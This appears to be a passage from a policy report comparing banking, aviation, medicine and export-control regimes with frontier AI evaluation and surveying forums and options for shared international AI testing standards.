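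Japanese banks did more than a third of international lending, but they feared being shut out of New York and London. They complained that the proposal was aimed at them, yet began raising large amounts of capital in April 1987, before any common rule bound them. They seem to have been responding to a foreign signal, although a booming stock market also made capital cheap to raise. The joint proposal succeeded where Volcker's suggestion had failed, much as a believable first commitment settles the game between Astria and Belmar.

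Japan still bargained over the terms. Its banks owned shares worth far more than they had paid, and they wanted to count 70% of these unrealised gains as capital, while the American and British proposal excluded them entirely. The three countries settled on 45% in September 1987. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors that had worked on the subject for years, agreed on a common framework that December, and central bank governors adopted it in 1988.

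The Basel Accord weights each asset by its risk. A bank that holds $100 million each of safe government bonds (weighted at 0%), mortgages (50%) and company loans (100%) has risk-weighted assets of $150 million. It needs capital of at least 8% of that, or $12 million, and half must be core capital, such as shareholders' equity. Amrein calls the 8% a compromise, reached after suggestions of 10% and 9%. It did not come from a theory of how banks fail. Governments can evidently share a threshold without basing it on a risk model, provided that most firms are already close to meeting it.

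Scholars disagree about whom the accord was meant to help. In *Resolving the regulator's dilemma*, Kapstein (1989) attributed the accord to market pressures, shared knowledge of the risks, and American and British leadership. In *Redistributive Cooperation*, Oatley and Nabors (1998) argued that American policymakers wanted to shift income from Japanese banks to American ones, and that the accord offered no joint gains. In their account, Japan agreed only because the United States used its financial market power to rule out the status quo.

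If that was the aim, investors did not expect it to succeed. *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* (1996) found that shareholders in Japanese banks gained 31.63% from the accord, while the effects on other banks' shareholders were not significant. Bryce Quillin also disputes that the accord was designed to curb Japan, because Japanese officials contributed much to the final text. Neither point rules out a redistributive motive, since a government can seek an advantage and fail to get it.

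The concession on shares later hurt the banks that had wanted it. Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of 1,000, core capital of 50 and unrealised gains of 80. It can count 36 of the gains, so its capital ratio is 8.6%. If the gains halve, it can count only 18, and the ratio falls to 6.8%. Japanese share prices collapsed in 1990, and many banks struggled to meet the minimum.

More than 100 countries had implemented the accord by the late 1990s, although it had no enforcement mechanism, as Quillin notes. Adoption did not guarantee safety. Oatley points out that a loan to a top-rated company carried the same weight as one to a heavily indebted start-up, so banks had reason to prefer the riskier loan because it paid more interest. A compute threshold creates a similar incentive, because a developer can look for dangerous capabilities that need less computation.

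### Aviation: how far to trust the home regulator

The regulator in the manufacturer's country certifies a new aircraft design, and importing countries usually then "validate" it against their own standards, relying on the first regulator's work as far as they trust it. *Aircraft Certification* (2022), a comparison by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that American and European standards and activities were largely similar because of a 2008 bilateral agreement.

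The two regulators still review manufacturers' work differently. Engineers at the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) evaluate the technical basis of a manufacturer's findings, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not customarily do independently. GAO could not judge whether the difference affected safety.

Europe's trust in the FAA had grown. AIN (2021) reported that EASA's director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that his agency had gradually become less involved in projects that the FAA approved. China had also moved closer to the American system in 2017, when the two countries' regulators agreed to recognise each other's airworthiness standards, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019).

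On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, five months after another had crashed in Indonesia. The two accidents killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and other countries followed. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, a day after its acting head had said the agency had no basis for such an order (*The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX*, The Regulatory Review, 2019). According to the aviation analysts CAPA, regulators had usually coordinated such decisions, with the manufacturer's home regulator in the lead.

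The Oman Observer's *China’s 737 move shows growing global aviation clout* (2019) suggested that China's grounding order might give Beijing extra leverage in trade talks with Washington. Other governments therefore had a reason to discount the order as a signal about safety. But they didn't need to trust China's motives, because they could see that two new aircraft of the same type had crashed.

The FAA commissioned a review of the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software by experts from ten countries, including China (Bellamy 2019). DW reported that the panel found the FAA had followed outdated procedures and lacked the staff and expertise to oversee the software properly. When the FAA ended its 20-month grounding of the aircraft, foreign regulators did not immediately follow (Reuters, *As regulators prepare to weigh in on 737 MAX, FAA's global dominance fades*). EASA made its own assessment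 before concluding that the modified aircraft was safe. Its director, Patrick Ky, promised more independent European review of American projects.

The crashes led other regulators to defer less to the FAA, but the system of bilateral agreements survived. Those regulators could check more closely because they had kept engineers capable of it. A safety institute that relied entirely on American test results could not do the same if it lost confidence in them.

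Political pressure can also distort recognition. In January 2026 President Trump threatened to decertify all Canadian-built aircraft unless Canada approved several American Gulfstream jets. AIN (2026) called revoking certificates over a trade dispute "highly unusual". Bloomberg Government's *Canada Greenlights All Gulfstream Jets After Trump Threats* (2026) reported that Canada certified the last two models on 23 February. The FAA's own approval was still conditional at the time. According to Newsday, Gulfstream had until the end of the year to prove that the aircraft worked properly where ice might form in the fuel system. The timing suggests coercion, though Canadian officials may have been about to approve the jets anyway.

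### Medicines: common evidence, separate decisions

The European Community began harmonising its members' medicine rules in the 1980s as it built a single market. American and Japanese regulators took up the idea, and in April 1990 the three regions' regulators and drug industry associations founded the body now called the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Lönngren gives this history in *Overview of recent developments in ICH*. The Community acted first to solve an internal problem, and then had experience to offer others.

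ICH writes guidelines on matters such as how to test whether a drug damages genes. A new guideline goes through five steps, which RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, sets out in more detail:

1. An expert group drafts a technical document and builds consensus on it.
2. The ICH assembly confirms that there is enough scientific agreement, and a draft guideline follows.
3. Regulators in each region consult on the draft.
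4. They adopt a final version.
5. Each region puts it into effect.

Drug companies used to compile a different set of data for each country. ICH's Common Technical Document, finalised in the early 2000s, largely ended this. *Pharmaceutical Industry Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa Collaborative Medicines Registration Initiative* explains that the document has five modules. The first contains regional material such as application forms and labels. The other four are the same everywhere and cover summaries, manufacturing quality, laboratory and animal studies, and clinical trials.

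Each regulator still decides for itself whether to approve the drug. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* compared 21 matched cases in the United States and Europe and found that 17 relied on the same pivotal trials, meaning those that mattered most to the decision. *FDA first to global follow-on* examined cancer drugs that the American regulator had approved first and found that in 19 of 28 later European approvals, the regulators used the same pivotal trials but differed on at least one part of the analysis.

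Australia fully matched the American decision in 5 of 18 cases, but its reviews were no faster in those cases, taking a median of 394 days compared with 382 for the rest. The study included only drugs that the later regulators approved, so it probably understates disagreement. The main saving comes from not repeating trials, which cost far more than reviewing their results.

Christoph's portable evaluation reports would be an AI equivalent. They would put test results in common modules and each country's release decision in a national module. Regulators could still disagree about what the results meant.

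ICH's history also shows a risk of letting companies write the rules. Industry representatives at first decided on standards jointly with regulators and chaired some committees. After criticism, ICH reserved the chair for regulators in 2012 and clarified their leading role in 2015, according to *Transnational pharmacogovernance*. The companies that signed the American accord of September 2026 plan to meet and set standards together, and could attract the same criticism.

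### Dual-use exports: one list, many licensing decisions

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, coordinates export controls on weapons and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It followed CoCom, a Cold War body in which any member could veto another's sale of listed goods to communist countries. Wassenaar's 42 members include the United States, Russia and most of Europe, but not China. They agree on control lists by consensus, then each writes the lists into its own law and decides alone whether to license a sale. If France denies a license to sell a machine tool to a particular buyer, Italy may still license a similar sale.

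In December 2013 the members added controls related to "intrusion software", which defeats a computer's defences to extract data or change how a program runs. Britain had proposed the controls amid reports that repressive governments were using European surveillance products against dissidents. The controls covered systems for creating, operating and delivering such software, and technology for developing it.

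Security researchers use much of the same knowledge to find and repair flaws. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in May 2015, researchers and companies objected that they might need a licence to tell a foreign firm about a flaw in its own product. The department shelved the proposal, and American negotiators asked the other members to change the text. In December 2017 the members exempted information exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. The American rule took effect only in 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement, whereas the EU had applied the controls since the end of 2014.

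Defining a danger by its use was difficult because attackers and defenders may use identical code, whereas inspectors can measure a machine tool's accuracy. Frontier models raise the same problem, since the reported jailbreak of Fable 5 was a request that defenders also make.

Consensus within the Wassenaar Arrangement has become harder to reach since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In 2024 the United States, Britain and several other members introduced similar controls on quantum computers and other technologies through their national laws, without waiting for consensus there. The arrangement has lasted partly because its members have few obligations under it.

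### Conditions for a lasting standard

The table compares the four cases with frontier AI on five conditions that seem to have helped governments reach agreements and keep them.

| Condition | Banking | Aviation | Medicines | Dual-use exports | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few key states | Yes: the US, UK and Japan settled the main terms | Yes: the US and EU, with China's influence growing | Yes: three founding regions | No: 42 members, each with a veto over the lists | Partly: few states matter most, but the US and China are rivals |
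| Measurable quantity | Yes: the capital ratio | Mostly: detailed design standards | Mostly: trial and laboratory results | For hardware, but not for intrusion software | Weak: computation is countable but a poor proxy, and test scores vary |
| Commercial gain from agreement | Strong: access to New York and London | Strong: easier exports | Strong: fewer repeated studies | Weak: controls prevent sales | Partly: fewer repeated tests, but an advantage for developers under lighter rules |
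| Inspection | National supervisors | Regulators audit manufacturers | Regulators examine data and factories | No international inspection | Weak: mostly voluntary access, with new EU powers |
| Slow enough change | Partly: banks soon found ways around the rules | Yes: designs last for decades | Yes: trials take years | Partly: software outpaced the lists | No: models change within months |

Frontier AI fully meets none of the five conditions, but the conditions don't all matter equally. Banking had no international inspectors, and national supervisors did not always share what they knew. In 1995 it emerged that Daiwa Bank had lost more than $1.1 billion through unauthorised trading in New York, and that Japan's finance ministry had failed to alert American regulators promptly. The accord survived because banks and governments still wanted to be seen to comply. Commercial gain may make up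 for weak inspection, at least while customers and investors care about compliance.

The medicines case suggests that measurement matters more if governments want to share evidence than if they only want to share a list. Lönngren, who then headed the European Medicines Agency, attributed ICH's success partly to its having few participants, with a common focus and comparable regulatory, technical and financial capacity. His own agency belonged to ICH, but the point is plausible. Joint tests by the AI safety institutes have shown how uneven the institutes' capacity is.

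### The case against reasoning from these industries

All four arrangements survived long enough for scholars to study them. A fair sample would also include failures, such as the dispute over genetically modified crops. The table therefore can't show how likely an AI agreement is, and different cases might have produced different conditions.

A more serious objection is that models may improve faster than governments can negotiate. The Basel negotiations took about 18 months from the joint proposal to the final accord, which was fast for international regulation. Suppose governments start negotiating a 50% limit on a hacking test when the best model scores 40%, and the best score rises by three percentage points a month. If the talks also took 18 months, the best model would score 94% by the end, and models above the limit would have existed for more than a year.

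Oatley made a similar objection to international banking rules in 2000. He argued that regulations quickly became obsolete and that disputes over who would gain delayed their revision. He preferred broad international principles, detailed national rules and a process for reviewing them. ICH has separate procedures for revising and maintaining guidelines. The pace of AI is therefore a stronger argument against a fixed test or threshold than against an agreed method for replacing tests.

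Secrecy weakens the analogy further. An intelligence agency may want to exploit a software flaw that a frontier model has found, and may not want other governments to know that the model can find it, whereas an aviation regulator has no use for a hidden defect in an airliner. The classified American threshold for cyber capability reflects such concerns. In this respect AI is much more like the exports that Wassenaar covers than like medicines, whose regulators all want to know whether a drug works.

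AI failures may also be less visible than plane crashes. Every regulator could see that two aircraft of the same type had crashed, but a company that is attacked may not know that the attacker used AI, let alone which model. Regulators can keep an aircraft on the ground, but once a developer has published a model's weights, people who have copied them can keep running the model whatever regulators later agree.

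## International forums: where a shared standard could be agreed

Bank supervisors used the Basel Committee to agree on a common capital rule, and drug regulators have ICH. Governments that want a common test for frontier models can choose among several forums, but most deal with AI in general. Only the European standards bodies have a direct way to give a technical document legal effect, and so far they have used it for AI other than frontier models.

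| Forum | Who takes part | Work on testing by December 2026 | Power to bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | National standards bodies, including those of the US and China | Early draft on testing systems that generate text | None, unless a law or contract cites the standard |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | European standards bodies | No frontier standard; first AI Act standard covers high-risk systems | Legal benefits for companies that follow a cited standard |
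| OECD reporting framework | Companies, mostly from G7 countries | 60 reports on companies' practices | None |
| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | 163 countries sent delegations to the first Dialogue | A summary of discussions and an annual scientific report | None |
| AI summits | Governments and companies | Company pledges on evaluation | None |
| China's AI partnerships | China and 28 other countries | None reported | Not reported |
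| US-led supply-chain accord | Nine governments | None reported | Not reported |

### How a draft becomes a standard

SC 42 writes AI standards for the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) has run its secretariat since the two bodies created it in 2017. ISO takes a standard through six stages:

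1. **Proposal.** National bodies vote on whether to start. A simple majority of the committee's participating members must agree, and at least five must supply experts.
2. **Preparation.** A working group drafts the text. Its members act as independent experts, even though national bodies nominate them.
3. **Committee.** The participating members comment and vote until they reach consensus on the content.
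4. **Enquiry.** All of ISO's national members have three months to comment and vote.
5. **Approval.** They have two more months for a final yes-or-no vote.
6. **Publication.** ISO issues the standard.

In each of its last two votes, an ISO standard needs the approval of two-thirds of the participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against. If 30 participating members and 10 other countries voted on a test of hacking ability, it would need approval from at least 20 of the 30 and no more than 10 votes against from all 40. Neither the United States nor China could block it alone, whereas any member of the Wassenaar Arrangement can block a change to its control lists. But a test adopted over American objections would achieve little, because most frontier developers are American and nobody has to use an ISO standard.

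The European process adds a step at the start and another at the end. The European Commission first asks two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard for a particular law, and their joint committee JTC 21 drafts it. After national bodies have voted and the standard is published, the Commission checks it against the law and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, regulators must then presume that a company following the standard complies with the law, and must prove otherwise if they disagree. *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022) explains that companies may still ignore the standard and interpret the law for themselves.

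European standards bodies prefer to adopt international standards, but these don't always fit EU law. For example, the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, do not match those of the AI Act, so the Commission requested a separate European standard. A company that sells worldwide may therefore follow both. Agreement in SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI, would not guarantee that the EU used the result.

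### Forty months for a standard, two for a model

Work on ISO/IEC 42001 began in August 2020. The draft followed in November 2022 and the final text in December 2023, according to the AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*. OpenAI released ChatGPT three weeks after the draft. The whole process took almost 40 months, which was not unusually slow, since Standards Norway's *Opplæringstrinn II*, a set of training slides, gives nine months for ISO's shortest path and up to 36 for its default.

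The European timetable was similar. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025, but JTC 21 missed the deadline. The first standard, EN 18286, took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, nearly 41 months after the request. It covers how providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, should manage quality. It has no test for frontier models, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything".

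Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 about two months after it announced Mythos. At that pace, a developer would release about 20 models in 40 months, and four or five even in nine months.

A late standard can also delay the law that relies on it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, says in its recitals that delayed standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. This supports the view that the EU postponed its high-risk rules because they were hard to implement. It doesn't rule out American pressure, since legislators were unlikely to mention that in a recital.

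The Commission avoided this problem for the duties on general-purpose models by using a code of practice, which took about ten months to write. It could still request a harmonised standard for frontier models. If it did so in January 2027 and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, the standard would take legal effect in mid-2030.

Standards bodies can work faster by using smaller drafting groups and fewer votes. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC asked a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts, and agreed that a standard could skip its final vote after a positive enquiry. Comments from that enquiry would have to wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Some critics already think large technology companies dominate the process, partly because the standards bodies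 don't pay most experts, and smaller drafting groups could make that worse.

A faster process would not necessarily produce a numerical limit either. Food scientists can specify how much lead is acceptable because they have reliable tests and long experience of the harm. Pouget and colleagues doubt that the experts on high-risk AI can do the same, and expect their standards to rely on expert judgement. Frontier evaluators have even less experience. A standard for frontier evaluations would probably describe how to run and report a test, and let governments or developers set the acceptable score.

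### The drafts closest to frontier testing

One SC 42 project, ISO/IEC 42119-8, would do part of this. It covers benchmarks and red-teaming for generative AI, including how to interpret and document the results. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) presents it as the first international standard of its kind. Work began in September 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. In June 2026 ISO still listed the project at the start of the drafting stage. The standard covers systems that take text and return text, so it would presumably leave out a hacking trial in which a model uses tools.

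This project is slow but worth watching because SC 42's members include both the United States and China. Singapore expected more than 35 national bodies, including those of both countries, at the April 2026 meeting where SC 42 was to discuss the project. The national institutes' Network has no Chinese member, so SC 42 is one of the few places where American and Chinese experts can work on the same testing method. They can do so without either government having to trust the other's results.

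Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026) describes a newer SC 42 project, still at a preliminary stage, on the safety of AI models, systems and applications. Gealy, of the French organisation SaferAI, leads that project and edits ISO/IEC 42119-8. He also co-edits the European standard on AI risk management and has contributed to the OECD's reporting framework. If these documents turn out to be similar, shared authorship may explain it better than any government's influence.

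The project most directly concerned with frontier models is American. In June 2026 ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited experts to help write a framework for managing risks such as advanced cyberattacks and biological threats. The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' association, supports the project. The US could later offer the finished text to SC 42. Other countries would then be negotiating over an American draft, which would give the US the advantage Astria had in the game of two testing standards.

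The standard could then closely resemble what developers already did, but that need not make it weak. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares companies' safety frameworks with international risk management standards and finds ways for each to strengthen the other. The frameworks contribute concrete mechanisms such as capability thresholds and triggers for new evaluations. But a standard that lets each company set its own thresholds would add little to Californian law.

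*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposed dividing the work between groups of different sizes. It rated the countries that signed the Seoul Declaration in 2024 high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy, and described them as best suited to setting safety thresholds. The proposal looks less practical now because the United States belongs to that group, and in 2026 its officials were campaigning against new AI rules.

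### Sixty company reports that nobody verifies

The G7's code of conduct for AI developers came out of the Hiroshima Process, which Japan started in 2023. Since February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published companies' own reports on how they apply the code. At the end of November 2026 the OECD's website listed 60 reports by about 44 organisations, 25 from the first cycle and 35 from 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had each reported twice. Meta, xAI and all Chinese companies had not reported, and the eligibility rules for the first cycle appear to exclude Chinese companies.

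*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examined the first 24 reports. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, and most answers were general and hard to verify. Companies described their red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and most did not clearly separate current practices from plans. Thirteen reports covered company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and only one focused mainly on specific models. A reader could not use the reports to compare two models' hacking abilities.

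Part of the problem was that many of the 39 questions were only about whether an organisation did something. The OECD doesn't check the answers and says that taking part does not certify compliance with the G7 code.

In May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a simpler version of the framework, aimed especially at smaller firms. More than 50 organisations promised to use it, but by the end of November fewer than half of them had a 2026 report on the OECD's list. Mistral was among those without one. Those that did report include the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school. Wider participation may improve AI governance generally, but it moves the framework further from frontier safety.

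The reports offer some evidence on how rules spread. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, describes an OECD analysis which found that companies emphasised EU legislation as an influence on their governance. Companies have a reason to mention laws they must obey, so this is weaker evidence than a change in their tests would be.

Bogen and colleagues also surveyed the AI community and received 110 responses, with researchers the largest group. About half of the respondents knew of the reporting framework but not in detail. The survey was about that framework, so it doesn't show whether officials think shared testing is feasible. Separate interviews by University of Tokyo researchers with 11 participating organisations are more relevant. The researchers heard objections to a proposal to score or rank the reports. Companies that object to having their reports ranked may well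 also object to published comparisons of their models.

### The UN, the summits and the scientific reports

The United Nations has the widest membership of any forum, and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a venue for discussing cooperation and sharing good practice. The first meeting, held in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. CADE's list of recurring themes includes unequal access to AI, human rights and the protection of children, but not safety testing.

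The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports growing agreement that gaps in computing power, data and skills affect which countries can govern AI. This bears indirectly on testing, because a country that can't run a frontier model can't check another country's evaluation of it. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) see the Dialogue as a rare opportunity when other routes to cooperation are closing. That is a good argument for keeping it, though a meeting of this size is unlikely to settle how an evaluator should prompt a model.

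The UN also has a scientific panel, which presented its annual report at the Dialogue. Governments can also draw on the International AI Safety Report, whose 2026 edition more than 100 experts prepared with the support of over 30 countries and international organisations. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* cites that edition for its claim that current tests often fail to predict real-world performance. Accepting this finding gives governments a shared reason to invest in better tests, which can help them agree on a standard, but it can also delay one by giving them good reason not to write today's tests into law.

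At the India summit in February 2026, several companies pledged to improve evaluations across languages and contexts. The Network's joint tests had already shown that models' safeguards often worked less well outside English. The pledge did not give companies a common test. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, and Britain will use its G20 presidency that year to seek an international agreement.

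### Chinese and American coalitions

Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. Its account doesn't mention safety testing. A year earlier, China had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. China's action plan, published at the same time, called for a system to test and evaluate AI risks but specified no tests or thresholds. Safety testing is therefore part of China's stated agenda but has not been prominent in its coalition-building.

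Under the American-led accord of November 2026, nine governments agreed instead to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, which summarises a Financial Times report. The summary does not mention model testing.

Either coalition could take up testing later, for instance by making its own tests a condition of access to chips or models. This would probably lead to two standards, each widely used within one coalition. SC 42 offers some protection against such a split because both powers already belong to it.

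### Four ways to share testing

Mutual recognition of evaluations needs no new organisation. It would spare developers repeated tests and give small countries results they could not produce themselves. Portable reports of the kind Christoph proposes would make foreign evaluations easier to judge.

The main objection is that repeating an evaluation has some value. Suppose each institute has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their mistakes were independent, the chance that both would miss it is 1%, compared with 10% if the second accepted the first's result. In practice, two institutes with similar methods would make similar mistakes. If the second caught only one in five of the first's misses, repeating the test would lower the risk to 8%, which might not justify a month's delay. An institute could also repeat a random fifth of foreign evaluations. This would let it keep skilled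 staff like those who allowed Europe's aviation regulator to check American work after the 737 MAX crashes.

An agreed minimum test set would make such checks easier. Every institute would run the same core tests on a new model and add others for its own concerns. Their results would be comparable, and a developer could not choose the country with the easiest test.

Replacing the core tasks before they leak or become saturated would be difficult. If institutes retired 100 tasks after each evaluation and five developers each released a model every two months, the institutes would need 3,000 new tasks a year. Governments would also have to share tasks that might help an attacker, which the United States has declined to do with its cyber benchmarks. Governments could instead agree on the method through SC 42 and have a smaller group of institutes replace the tasks, since ISO's procedures are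 far too slow to keep replacing them.

Certifying evaluators would address a different problem. The September 2026 accord requires American developers to use an outside auditor or evaluator, and Illinois will require yearly audits, but neither creates an international list of people competent to test a frontier model. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* calls for qualified examiners and suggests borrowing assurance practices from financial services. Certification could also be specialised. Kenya's institute might qualify to grade answers in Kiswahili, a language in which AI judges performed poorly in the joint tests, and other countries could then rely on its grading without asking it to run a whole evaluation.

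A certificate would show that an evaluator followed the accepted procedure, but not that the procedure detects danger. Qualified evaluators are scarce, and many have worked for the developers they would examine. A certificate also would not give an evaluator access to an unreleased model. Certification is therefore most useful once governments have agreed on a method and secured access to the models.

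An international agency could in principle solve all these problems. A treaty could give it the right to test American and Chinese models in the same way, and small countries could share its staff. Governments created a similar agency during the Cold War. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic energy agency in December 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency began work in July 1957.

That precedent is less encouraging than it looks. The process took three and a half years, and nuclear inspectors can measure and seal physical material, whereas someone can copy a model's weights in secret. An agency that held unreleased models would be an obvious target for theft, and it would need the consent of the two countries with the leading developers. President Trump rejected global regulation in November 2026. At Evian, governments created no formal institution, and the company leaders disagreed.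 *Évian 2026* (Policy Center for the New South, 2026) reports that Sam Altman favoured technical standards and testing regimes with broad participation, while Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis wanted closer coordination among democracies and tighter export controls on China.

A smaller agency might be easier to create. It could maintain the common tasks, compare institutes' scores on models that anyone can download, and publish the differences, but it would have no power to stop a release. Neither the United States nor China would have to hand over an unreleased model.
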